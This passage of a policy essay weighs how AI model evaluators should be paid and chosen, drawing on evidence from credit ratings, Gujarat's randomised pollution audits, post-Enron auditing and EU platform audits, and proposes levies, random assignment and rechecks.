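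If the money comes from general taxation, the public pays costs that developers should bear. Charging developers a levy and giving the proceeds to the institute would easily fix this. The two-company levy would more than cover the British institute's budget. There is a precedent for this kind of mixed funding, as the US government and car makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution.

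Politics is a harder problem. In 2024 nine countries and the European Commission formed a network of AI safety institutes, which in December 2025 became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping the word "safety" is weak evidence that governments' interests had moved. The American body has far fewer resources than the British one, and it answers to a president who has praised the companies for policing themselves. Governments also want their own AI companies to succeed, so a minister may not want to hear bad news from an institute about a national champion. A levy would protect the institute's budget from this, but it wouldn't stop a new government from replacing the director or changing what the staff test.

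Several institutes in different countries provide a partial safeguard. The British one doesn't take orders from the White House, so it could keep testing American models if the US government lost interest, but only while American companies allowed it, because developers take part voluntarily. State institutes would also struggle to match a salary of $503,000, though the British institute's size suggests that some people will work for less.

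### How far this has got

By December 2026, no fund that takes developers' money and assigns evaluators to them seems to have started work. The closest is the AI Safety Fund, which uses company and philanthropic money to support safety research but doesn't send examiners to the companies that pay for it. The independent Meridian Institute ran it at first. The clearinghouse and compulsory insurance are still proposals. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own examiners, and OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors itself.

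A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture, about three times what it would owe under a 0.1% levy. It could put part of that investment into a trust for several years and let independent trustees choose evaluators from any group that met its security requirements. This would not require a law or competitors' agreement. Anthropic would give up only the choice of examiner, which it has already said agencies could take over in high-stakes cases.

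## Whether the payer biases the verdict: evidence from credit ratings

The dispute over fixed fees, refusals and levies depends partly on whether a fee from the examined company changes what the examiner reports. There are hardly any data on this for AI, but there are much more for bonds, because rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond sellers about fifty years ago, and economists have studied the results.

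A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The companies and banks that sell bonds are called issuers. A credit rating agency grades the chance that an issuer won't repay a bond. The scale runs from AAA for the safest bonds down through AA, A and BBB to the grades traders call junk.

### How sellers came to pay

Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let subscribers share ratings with people who hadn't paid, while more complicated borrowing made ratings more expensive to produce. Issuers were willing to pay because a good rating lets them borrow more cheaply. Smith and Walter concluded in *Rating Agencies* that no other commercial model seemed feasible, since ratings are public. AI safety reports have the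 same problem because they do the most good when everyone can read them, which leaves nobody with much reason to buy one.

Regulators then gave investors a reason to want high ratings, whether or not they were accurate. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of approved agencies to enforce its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. It never defined how an agency could win approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). By 2008 at least 44 SEC rules used ratings. An investor who can hold less capital against a higher-rated bond may welcome a generous rating as much as the seller does.

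The issuer-pays model also allowed issuers to shop for ratings. An issuer could show a deal to several agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the one with the most favorable view. The agency usually earned its full fee only if the issuer published the rating, so its payment was effectively contingent on the issuer accepting the result. Investors never saw the rejected opinions. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

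### When a kind rating pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models when an agency would give in to this pressure. Suppose an agency privately concludes that a bond is bad. If it says so, the issuer won't buy the rating, and the agency earns nothing today but keeps its future profits, R. If it calls the bond good, it collects a fee, f, but there is a chance, p, that the bond defaults and investors realise the agency misled them. They then stop trusting it, and it loses R.

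Honesty is therefore worth R, and a kind rating is worth f + (1 − p)R. The kind rating pays better whenever

f > pR

This simplifies the original, in which p is the chance that a bad bond defaults multiplied by the accuracy of the agency's private information.

A rating agency might earn a $2 million fee for an inflated rating but lose $15 million in future profits if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the agency gains $500,000 by inflating. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is $4.5 million, and the agency loses $2.5 million overall. The break-even point is a chance of about 13%. The same people with the same fee would behave differently in a market where mistakes come to light more often.

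Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies will inflate ratings more in booms, when few bonds default and more investors take them at face value. Competition doesn't necessarily help, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance to get a favorable rating.

Bolton and colleagues also tested remedies in their model. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main agencies that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. The agency then earns the same fee either way, so it has no reason to lie. But issuers can still hide ratings they dislike, so Bolton and colleagues would also make agencies disclose every rating they produce. They warn that these remedies could also weaken an agency's incentive to investigate carefully, since a sloppy rating would earn the same fee.

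OpenAI's and Apollo's rules against payment by result resemble the Cuomo agreement, but the model leaves out the next contract. Even with a fixed $2 million fee, the hypothetical evaluator described earlier would lose $600,000 in expected income by writing a harsh report. If exposure would cost it $15 million in future income, a mild report would be more profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 4%. With a contingent fee, that threshold was 13%. A fixed fee is clearly better, but it is not enough if outsiders almost never catch a mistake.

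### Three studies of inflated ratings

S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors to charging issuers makes an unusually good test, because Moody's was already charging issuers and can serve as a benchmark. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

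The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies that adopted issuer-pays became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those that investors still paid. The higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found may therefore reflect better information, perhaps because issuers tell more to an agency they have hired. But better information doesn't easily explain why ratings rose mainly where the fees were larger. Issuer payment could improve accuracy and still inflate ratings, since an agency can get better at ranking bonds while rating them all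 a little too high. Similarly, a paid AI evaluator might learn more than an outsider but understate the problems it found.

The mortgage boom produced much larger distortions. Banks pooled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into slices, with the safest slice repaid first. A rating agency used a computer model to estimate how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, but could adjust the estimate. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a top agency frequently adjusted its model's estimate upward.

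In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) reported that the agency added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO that the model allowed to be rated AAA, and that 84% of its adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals that the model rated lowest, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency allowed 69.4%. In the fifth that it rated highest, the model allowed about 85% and the agency added almost nothing. The adjustments therefore made very different deals look more alike. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments did not improve on the model, as human judgement sometimes can.

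This doesn't prove that fees caused the adjustments, since the draft covers only one agency and doesn't compare it with an investor-paid one. Direct evidence of motive is thin. One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", but Griffin and Tang point out that such messages were a few embarrassing examples among more than two million the SEC examined.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, come closer to measuring the effect of the client relationship itself. They studied 1,404 pairings of a deal and a rating agency, for mortgage-backed and similar securities issued between 1999 and 2011. For each pairing they measured how much business the issuer gave that agency in a year. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch. The study controlled for the quality of the underlying loans, cash reserves, insurance and any issuer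 characteristics that stayed constant.

Efing and Hau found that issuers got better ratings from the agencies they used more. They measured each rating by the extra interest that investors typically demand at that grade. When an issuer and an agency did one standard deviation more business together, the extra interest implied by the deal's rating was lower by 41% relative to the average. The improvement was larger for complicated deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as the incentive condition would predict, since mistakes are harder to catch in complicated deals and come to light less often in a boom.

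The causation could run the other way, with issuers taking more business to agencies that were already generous. This hardly matters for deciding how to pay evaluators, because the issuer's freedom to choose its agency causes the harm either way.

A related study, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA slices of CDOs were more likely to default if both Moody's and S&P had rated them than if only one had. If issuers had simply picked the friendlier agency, CDOs with one rating should have done worst, because the other agency had presumably disliked them. The two agencies often disagreed about the underlying assumptions but still typically approved AAA slices of the same size. These findings weaken the case for relying on several paid evaluators to keep one another honest. That may work if each fears being embarrassed by another, but not if each mainly fears losing work to a more lenient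 one.

### Reputation and investor-paid rivals

The best evidence on the other side is a Federal Reserve study by Covitz and Harrison (2004), *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. It matched about 2,000 rating changes at Moody's and S&P with bond prices. If an agency delayed a downgrade to please a client, investors would often discover the problem themselves, and the bond's price would fall well before the downgrade. The study used how far the market anticipated downgrades to test whether conflicts of interest affected ratings, and concluded that agencies acted mainly to protect their reputations.

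Covitz and Harrison's finding can be partly reconciled with the mortgage studies. They studied an earlier period and ordinary issuers whose bond prices investors could follow. Corporate defaults are public, and a corporate bond is fairly easy to understand. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 banks arranged 80% of the business, so losing one client was a much bigger threat, and the deals were so complicated that mistakes could stay hidden for years. Reputation seems to have worked as a check when mistakes were likely to be caught and no client was very important.

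A rival whom issuers don't pay can improve the ratings of an agency they do pay. Han Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (2014) compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors for its ratings, began to cover them. S&P's ratings improved, apparently because S&P became more worried about its reputation. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary, published under the same title, Xia used about 12,000 observations of 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, and S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to credit risk.

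S&P reacted only when Egan-Jones gave the lower rating, which suggests that S&P wasn't just copying. Egan-Jones may have chosen to cover companies that were about to get more attention anyway, although Xia used three methods to check that its coverage was the cause. By contrast, Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that when Fitch, which issuers pay, gained market share, ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative.

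This suggests that a few AI evaluators who refuse developers' money might improve the work of those who accept it, provided both groups examine the same things.

Ratings are not necessarily better when investors pay, because investors have interests too. Many insurers can hold less capital against higher-rated bonds, so they like bonds that combine a high rating with a high yield. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) reports that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, particularly the kinds of bonds insurers usually buy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes at least three occasions when Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst, learned whether a client was betting on or against a company.

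Direct comparisons of rating agencies have had mixed results. Efing and Hau cite one in which Rapid Ratings, an agency that subscribers pay, was quicker and more accurate than Moody's. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025), Qin and Zhou compared Egan-Jones with each of the three large agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. They concluded that neither way of paying produces stricter or more accurate ratings.

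A fee from the examined party seems to bias findings in its favour, but skill, staff and reputation can outweigh that bias. Readers who know who paid for an AI evaluation can therefore guess which way it might lean, but they learn much less about how good it is. Insurers or business customers who paid for evaluations would also bring their own bias. For example, a bank that has already built its systems on a particular model might be relieved to read that the model is safe.

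### The reform that Congress ordered

After the financial crisis, Congress came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker wrote a provision into the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, that required the SEC to study a system in which a public utility or self-regulatory body would assign agencies to rate mortgage-backed and similar securities. The SEC then had to adopt that system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public and investors, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

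SEC staff delivered the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012, noting that the Commission itself had expressed no view. According to the law firm Orrick, the study considered three options. The SEC could set up the assignment system, strengthen an existing rule that makes issuers share their data with agencies they haven't hired so that those agencies can publish their own ratings, or change how agencies earn their money. The staff chose none of these and recommended a roundtable.

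The roundtable took place on 14 May 2013. Two months later, in the Senate speech *Credit Rating Agencies*, Franken (2013) was still describing the problem he had raised when Congress debated the law. The SEC never set up the assignment system, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

Opponents had some reasonable arguments. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, accepted that issuer-pays creates potential conflicts but said that a conflict doesn't by itself cause harm. The mortgage evidence makes that argument look weak for the securities Congress had in mind. SIFMA also said that every model discussed at the roundtable had conflicts of its own, and the Egan-Jones evidence supports this.

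Issuer-pays has also survived because selling ratings to investors is a poor business. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a model in which agencies paid by investors produce more accurate ratings but can't take over the market, partly because investors who don't pay also benefit. It is also hard for new agencies to enter the market. As of March 2024 the SEC recognised ten agencies, and the three largest earned 91% of the revenue. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities, according to the firm's press release (Egan-Jones, 2026). Egan-Jones expects to address the SEC's concerns.

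Congress made assigning credit raters the default but let the regulator avoid it by finding something better, and the regulator never quite decided. Anthropic's proposed framework is weaker than that failed provision because it leaves random assignment optional. The lesson for AI is mostly about drafting, since a law meant to ensure assignment would need a deadline and a named body to do the assigning.

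### How AI evaluation differs

| | Corporate bonds | Mortgage-era securities | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying clients | Many companies | A dozen banks for most of a subprime sample | A handful of developers |
| Who loses money if the verdict is wrong | Investors | Investors | Mostly people who never read it |
| How mistakes come to light | Defaults over the years | Mass downgrades in 2007 and 2008 | Occasional incidents |
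| Form of the verdict | A letter grade | A letter grade | A written report |

AI evaluation resembles the mortgage market more than the corporate bond market, and on several points it looks worse. If an agency rates a thousand bonds and expects 1% of them to default, it should see about ten defaults, and fifty would show that something is wrong. But suppose evaluators examine ten AI models a year and report a 1% chance of a serious incident for each. If they are right, there will be about one incident in a decade. If the true chance is 5%, there will be about one every two years, and after the first one or two, nobody could tell whether the evaluators had been too lenient or just unlucky.

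Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they admit is generous even for bonds. For AI, the chance of exposure probably depends on the kind of work. If an evaluator approves a safeguard and a hacker breaks it the next week, the mistake is public. But if an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, the mistake could go unnoticed for years. Fees are therefore more dangerous in evaluations of loss of control than in tests of safeguards, although the same evaluators often do both.

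The other term in the condition, R, may also be smaller for AI evaluators than for rating agencies. A rating agency that loses investors' trust also loses issuers' business, because issuers pay for ratings that investors believe. Few of a developer's customers choose a model because of an evaluator's report, so a developer might keep hiring an evaluator that the public no longer believed.

But the same fact gives a developer less reason to want a favorable report. A better rating saved issuers money on every bond, whereas a favorable AI evaluation earns the developer some good publicity and perhaps an easier conversation with regulators. The legal shield in a law like SB 813 would change this, because a certificate would then be worth a lot of money whether or not anyone believed it, just as ratings were after regulators wrote them into their rules.

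One advantage AI evaluators have over rating agencies is that several are nonprofits whose staff took the job because they worry about the risks of AI. Nobody knows how far this offsets the evaluators' dependence on a few clients.

### Data that would settle it

The bond studies are a fairly good guide to what data to collect on evaluators. The simplest design would have a paid and an unpaid evaluator examine the same model at the same time, with equal access and without seeing each other's drafts. If unpaid evaluators report an average of ten serious problems per model and paid ones report eight, and the counts vary as much as random counts usually do, a study would need about 35 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a handful of developers each release several models a year, testing that many models might take two years.

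A gap between evaluators' verdicts could reflect skill instead of money, which is a serious problem when there are so few evaluators. METR might be better than Faculty, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing one rating agency's ratings before and after a change in who paid it, with a second agency as the benchmark. Researchers could do the same with an evaluator that starts or stops charging developers. Apollo's move to a for-profit company would not work for this because Apollo already charged fees, but more evaluators will probably have to choose whether to charge developers as laws create demand for audits.

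Efing and Hau's method needs only the share of an evaluator's income that comes from each developer, which evaluators already know. If they published it with each report, researchers could check whether larger clients get milder findings. Griffin and Tang's method needs a record of the evaluator's judgement, so an evaluator could write down before testing what result would count as a serious problem, and keep its first draft. Researchers could then count how often the published conclusion was milder than the evaluator's own rule implied, and check whether later incidents or newly found vulnerabilities justified the difference.

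Shopping is the hardest part to observe because it involves reports that nobody publishes. A public register could list every outside evaluation when the developer commissions it, with the evaluator's name, the payment terms and the planned subject, so that a missing report would be obvious. The register would not need to reveal a model's weaknesses.

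## Whether breaking the link between client and auditor works: evidence from auditing

Bond issuers have never had to pay for a rating from an agency that somebody else picked, so the bond studies can't show whether industry money still biases examiners when the paying company can't choose them. The best evidence on that comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who picked a factory's auditor and where the auditor's fee came from, then sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements.

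### Factory audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside pollution audits in 1996, after farmers sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal. An auditor visits a plant on about three days a year, samples its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original scheme, the plant hired and paid the auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, each audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

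Regulators, auditors and plant owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable, and low prices may explain why. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors both said a report could cost as little as 10,000, a price at which some auditors presumably never took the readings.

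The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers drew lots, leaving 240 plants under the old rules and moving 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
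3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the researchers also rechecked plants under the old rules. The plants' auditors had reported that 7% of them exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but in the rechecks 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant obeying the rules.

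Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some bias remained, since 39% of the particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

The most useful comparison for AI is within the audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned it to than at plants that had hired it. Neither better auditors joining the new system nor a general improvement in the firms' honesty can explain this gap. In Gujarat, the terms of the job made a large difference to what the same firm reported, though AI evaluators may resist pressure because they care about safety.

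### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the fall as 28% for both air and water. The evidence is better for water, as the estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been chance.

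A few very dirty plants under the old rules also contributed a lot to the measured fall in emissions. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the average fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had a record of breaking the rules and their other samples were also high. Their argument is fair, but the effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting.

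The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The Board's penalties explain fairly well why those plants responded. The Board issued a closure notice or a disconnection order over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, compared with under 10% when a plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour at plants that had reason to expect a severe penalty.

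### Four changes at once

The sample was too small to test the changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the central pool, the higher fee or the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Rechecks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still win customers. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

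Accuracy pay is the only part of the new system with some separate evidence, because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling gradually, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. This comparison wasn't randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

This result complicates the case made by AI evaluators who want to ban any payment that depends on findings. Gujarat's bonus depended on what auditors reported, but it rewarded them for matching an independent recheck, whether the verdict was favorable or not. A ban on contingent payment would be better if it allowed bonuses of this kind.

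The central pool also held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment tested auditors whose pay had nothing to do with the plants. It did not test whether auditors remain reliable when industry funds the pool. A levy on developers would come close to the experiment's arrangement if the developers couldn't withdraw it, so a compulsory fund seems a better match than the voluntary pools some have proposed for AI.

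### What Gujarat kept

The Board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which it got in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and J-PAL notes that neither auditors nor regulators have any say in the match. Plants once again pay for the audits, at a fixed price. Their money may pass through a central account, but the sources leave this unclear. A summary of the researchers' grant report on the website Grantome mentions central payment, while J-PAL's description doesn't.

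The rechecks did not continue under the reform. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, which announced the reform, included a promise that somebody would double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that Board officials were still only reading the reports, without sending anyone back to the plants. 3ie, which funds policy evaluations and helped pay for this one, suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have been the reason. Since only the rechecks had exposed the false reports, nobody can tell how honest the audits have been since 2015.

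India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), had a different complaint. In *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*, which covers the years up to 2020–21, CAG found that the state hadn't assessed how much pollution each type of industry could cause and hadn't published the environmental information, and that this "defeated" the scheme's "very purpose". Changing who chooses the auditor therefore doesn't guarantee that the state will make good use of the audit.

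Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered copying Gujarat but changed nothing, partly because they had no outside auditors to assign. India adopted national audit rules in 2025, but accounts of them conflict. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a random process will assign projects to auditors. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from who pays. Both could be true if random assignment applies only to audits that the government orders. In that case, companies could still hire and pay their own auditors for other audits, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment showed in 2013 to produce unreliable reports.

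### Company accounts after Enron

The United States took the opposite approach with company accounts. It has inspectors check the auditors but does not assign auditors to companies. The turning point was the collapse of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

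Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, and Enron supplied roughly 0.6% of it. Under the incentive condition from the ratings literature, Andersen should have been honest, because it was risking far more than it stood to gain. It lost nearly all its business in 2002, after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save it. But Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner who ran the account than to the firm as a whole. Whoever runs Accenture's Anthropic account could face the same pressure to keep a client.

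Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of independent directors. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress left this out of the Act. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

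The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, but clients still pay their own auditors.

The levy for 2026 is $306 million, down 18.4% from 2025. CFO Dive reports a 9.4% cut in the PCAOB's budget, to $362 million. Companies that issue securities pay $280.3 million of the levy, and brokers and dealers pay $25.7 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. The chair's pay fell by 52% and other board members' by 42%. The SEC has to approve the budget. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, likened the levy to a tax on public companies in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The SEC also has a regular say in the inspectors' work through the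 quarterly meetings and written updates described in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*.

Because the levy is compulsory, no listed company can punish the PCAOB by leaving, as OpenAI could leave a voluntary AI fund. But the government can still cut the levy, and it did so by almost a fifth in one year. The cut may have been sensible, and Atkins said he still considers the PCAOB's mission crucial. An AI levy would be equally exposed to a government that wanted less inspection, though a law could reduce this risk by fixing the rate for several years.

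### Do fees soften auditors' warnings?

Because companies still pay their auditors, accounting researchers have looked for signs that larger fees buy milder reports. Many study going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states that a company may not survive the coming year. Companies hate these warnings, which can frighten lenders.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between going-concern warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or the two combined. They suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs the gain from pleasing a client. A later study, *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies*, examined 203 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and also found no significant link.

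In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned more from consulting for a struggling client were less likely to warn that it might fail. But the same auditors also made fewer mistakes about which companies would fail. Perhaps consulting taught them more about the client, as the profession has long claimed. If so, they would have issued fewer warnings partly because they raised fewer false alarms.

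The findings of no effect are weaker than they look. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern warnings are too blunt a measure to reveal bias, and a rough calculation supports this. If 203 bankrupt companies were split evenly between high and low fees, and auditors issued warnings for half of the low payers, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20 percentage points. A fee that suppressed one warning in ten would probably go unnoticed.

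Auditors also have unusually strong reasons to be honest when deciding whether to issue a going-concern warning. If a company collapses a few months after a clean report, everyone can see the mistake, and investors can sue. The accounting evidence is therefore reassuring about judgments that are soon proved right or wrong, but we can learn little from it about other judgments, such as whether a model will deceive its developer.

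### Europe's platform audits and supervisory fee

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, combines a client-paid audit with a levy. Each of the largest platforms and search engines must commission an independent audit every year at its own expense, and it chooses the auditor. The Act bans fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who have recently sold audit-related services to the platform.

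Several of the first audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024, contained negative conclusions. A client that pays therefore doesn't always get a clean report. But the European scheme has no equivalent of Gujarat's rechecks, so readers can't tell from the reports how many failures the auditors missed or described too kindly. Many of the Act's requirements also call for judgement, such as deciding whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks to society. AI evaluation depends on similar judgements, unlike measuring pollution from a chimney.

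The platforms also pay the European Commission an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. According to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025), the fee depends on each service's average number of monthly users. Foo, in *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*, reports that the fee is 0.05% of worldwide net income and also varies with whether the company made a profit.

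Meta and TikTok sued, arguing that the method produced disproportionate fees. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The companies won on procedure, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in an implementing act, a rule for applying a law. Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission's decision setting Meta's supervisory fee* reports that the court considered the method an essential element of the fee, which belonged in a delegated act that the European Parliament can veto. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected this, and the companies got no money back.

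The principle of charging companies for their own supervision survived, but the way the charge was calculated caused trouble. Lawmakers who want an AI levy should write the formula into the law itself, because developers can afford good lawyers to challenge the charge. They should also avoid basing the levy on net income. A developer that invested $40 billion and made a loss would then owe nothing, but it would owe $20 million under Koivula and Tlaie's levy on capital spending.

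| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before 2015 | The plant | The plant | The Board, on paper |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, by lot | A central pool of research money | Engineering colleges, on site |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, by lot | The plant, at a fixed price | The Board, on paper as of 2019 |
| US company accounts | Independent directors of the company | The company | The PCAOB, funded by a levy |
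| EU platform audits | The platform | The platform | The Commission, funded by a fee |

### What would carry over to AI

A similar reform would probably improve AI evaluation less than it improved auditing in Gujarat. Auditors in Gujarat's old market often sold made-up numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. There is less dishonesty to remove from AI evaluation, and what remains is likely to be in which findings evaluators emphasize.

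Random assignment would also work differently with so few AI evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served the plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They also note that reputation can work better in a concentrated market, though they doubt it is enough without a regulator.

In a small field, the threat of striking off an evaluator is also less believable. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and regulators have had reason to avoid losing another ever since. Gujarat could strike off one auditor in 42 with little disruption, but if an AI regulator struck off one of three qualified evaluators, the other two would have to take on its work. Smaller penalties, such as the cut in pay for inaccurate auditors in Gujarat, would be easier to use.

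The fixed fee matters less today because the leading evaluators are not competing on price. This could change once the Illinois audits begin. A developer that needs a compliance report and doesn't care what is in it will look for a cheap one, and an auditor can cut costs most easily by testing less. A minimum fee, or a minimum number of hours, would make this harder.

Rechecks seem the most promising feature to copy, and in one respect they would be easier for AI. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can run the same tests on the same system months later. The rechecker should be ineligible for the main contract. Gujarat used engineering colleges that weren't allowed to audit the plants, and the UK AI Security Institute could play a similar role because it doesn't sell evaluations. The second team could repeat just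 20% of the tests. Judgements would be harder to recheck, but the team could read the same evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the original.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former head of Bihar's pollution board, told Mongabay-India that information about violations is useful only if the authorities act on it. No American body has comparable power over AI models. If an honest report leads to nothing more than brief bad publicity, assigning the evaluator may improve the report without making the model any safer.

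### What a pilot would have to measure

A pilot could randomise test areas, because there are too few developers to randomise as the economists randomised plants. For each new model, one draw would decide whether the developer or a neutral body picks the evaluator for cyber safeguards, for example, and another would decide who picks the evaluator for biology. Paying every evaluator the same fixed fee from the same fund would isolate the effect of who chooses the evaluator, which Gujarat's experiment couldn't do. As in Gujarat, some evaluators should work under both arrangements, so that differences in skill don't distort the result.

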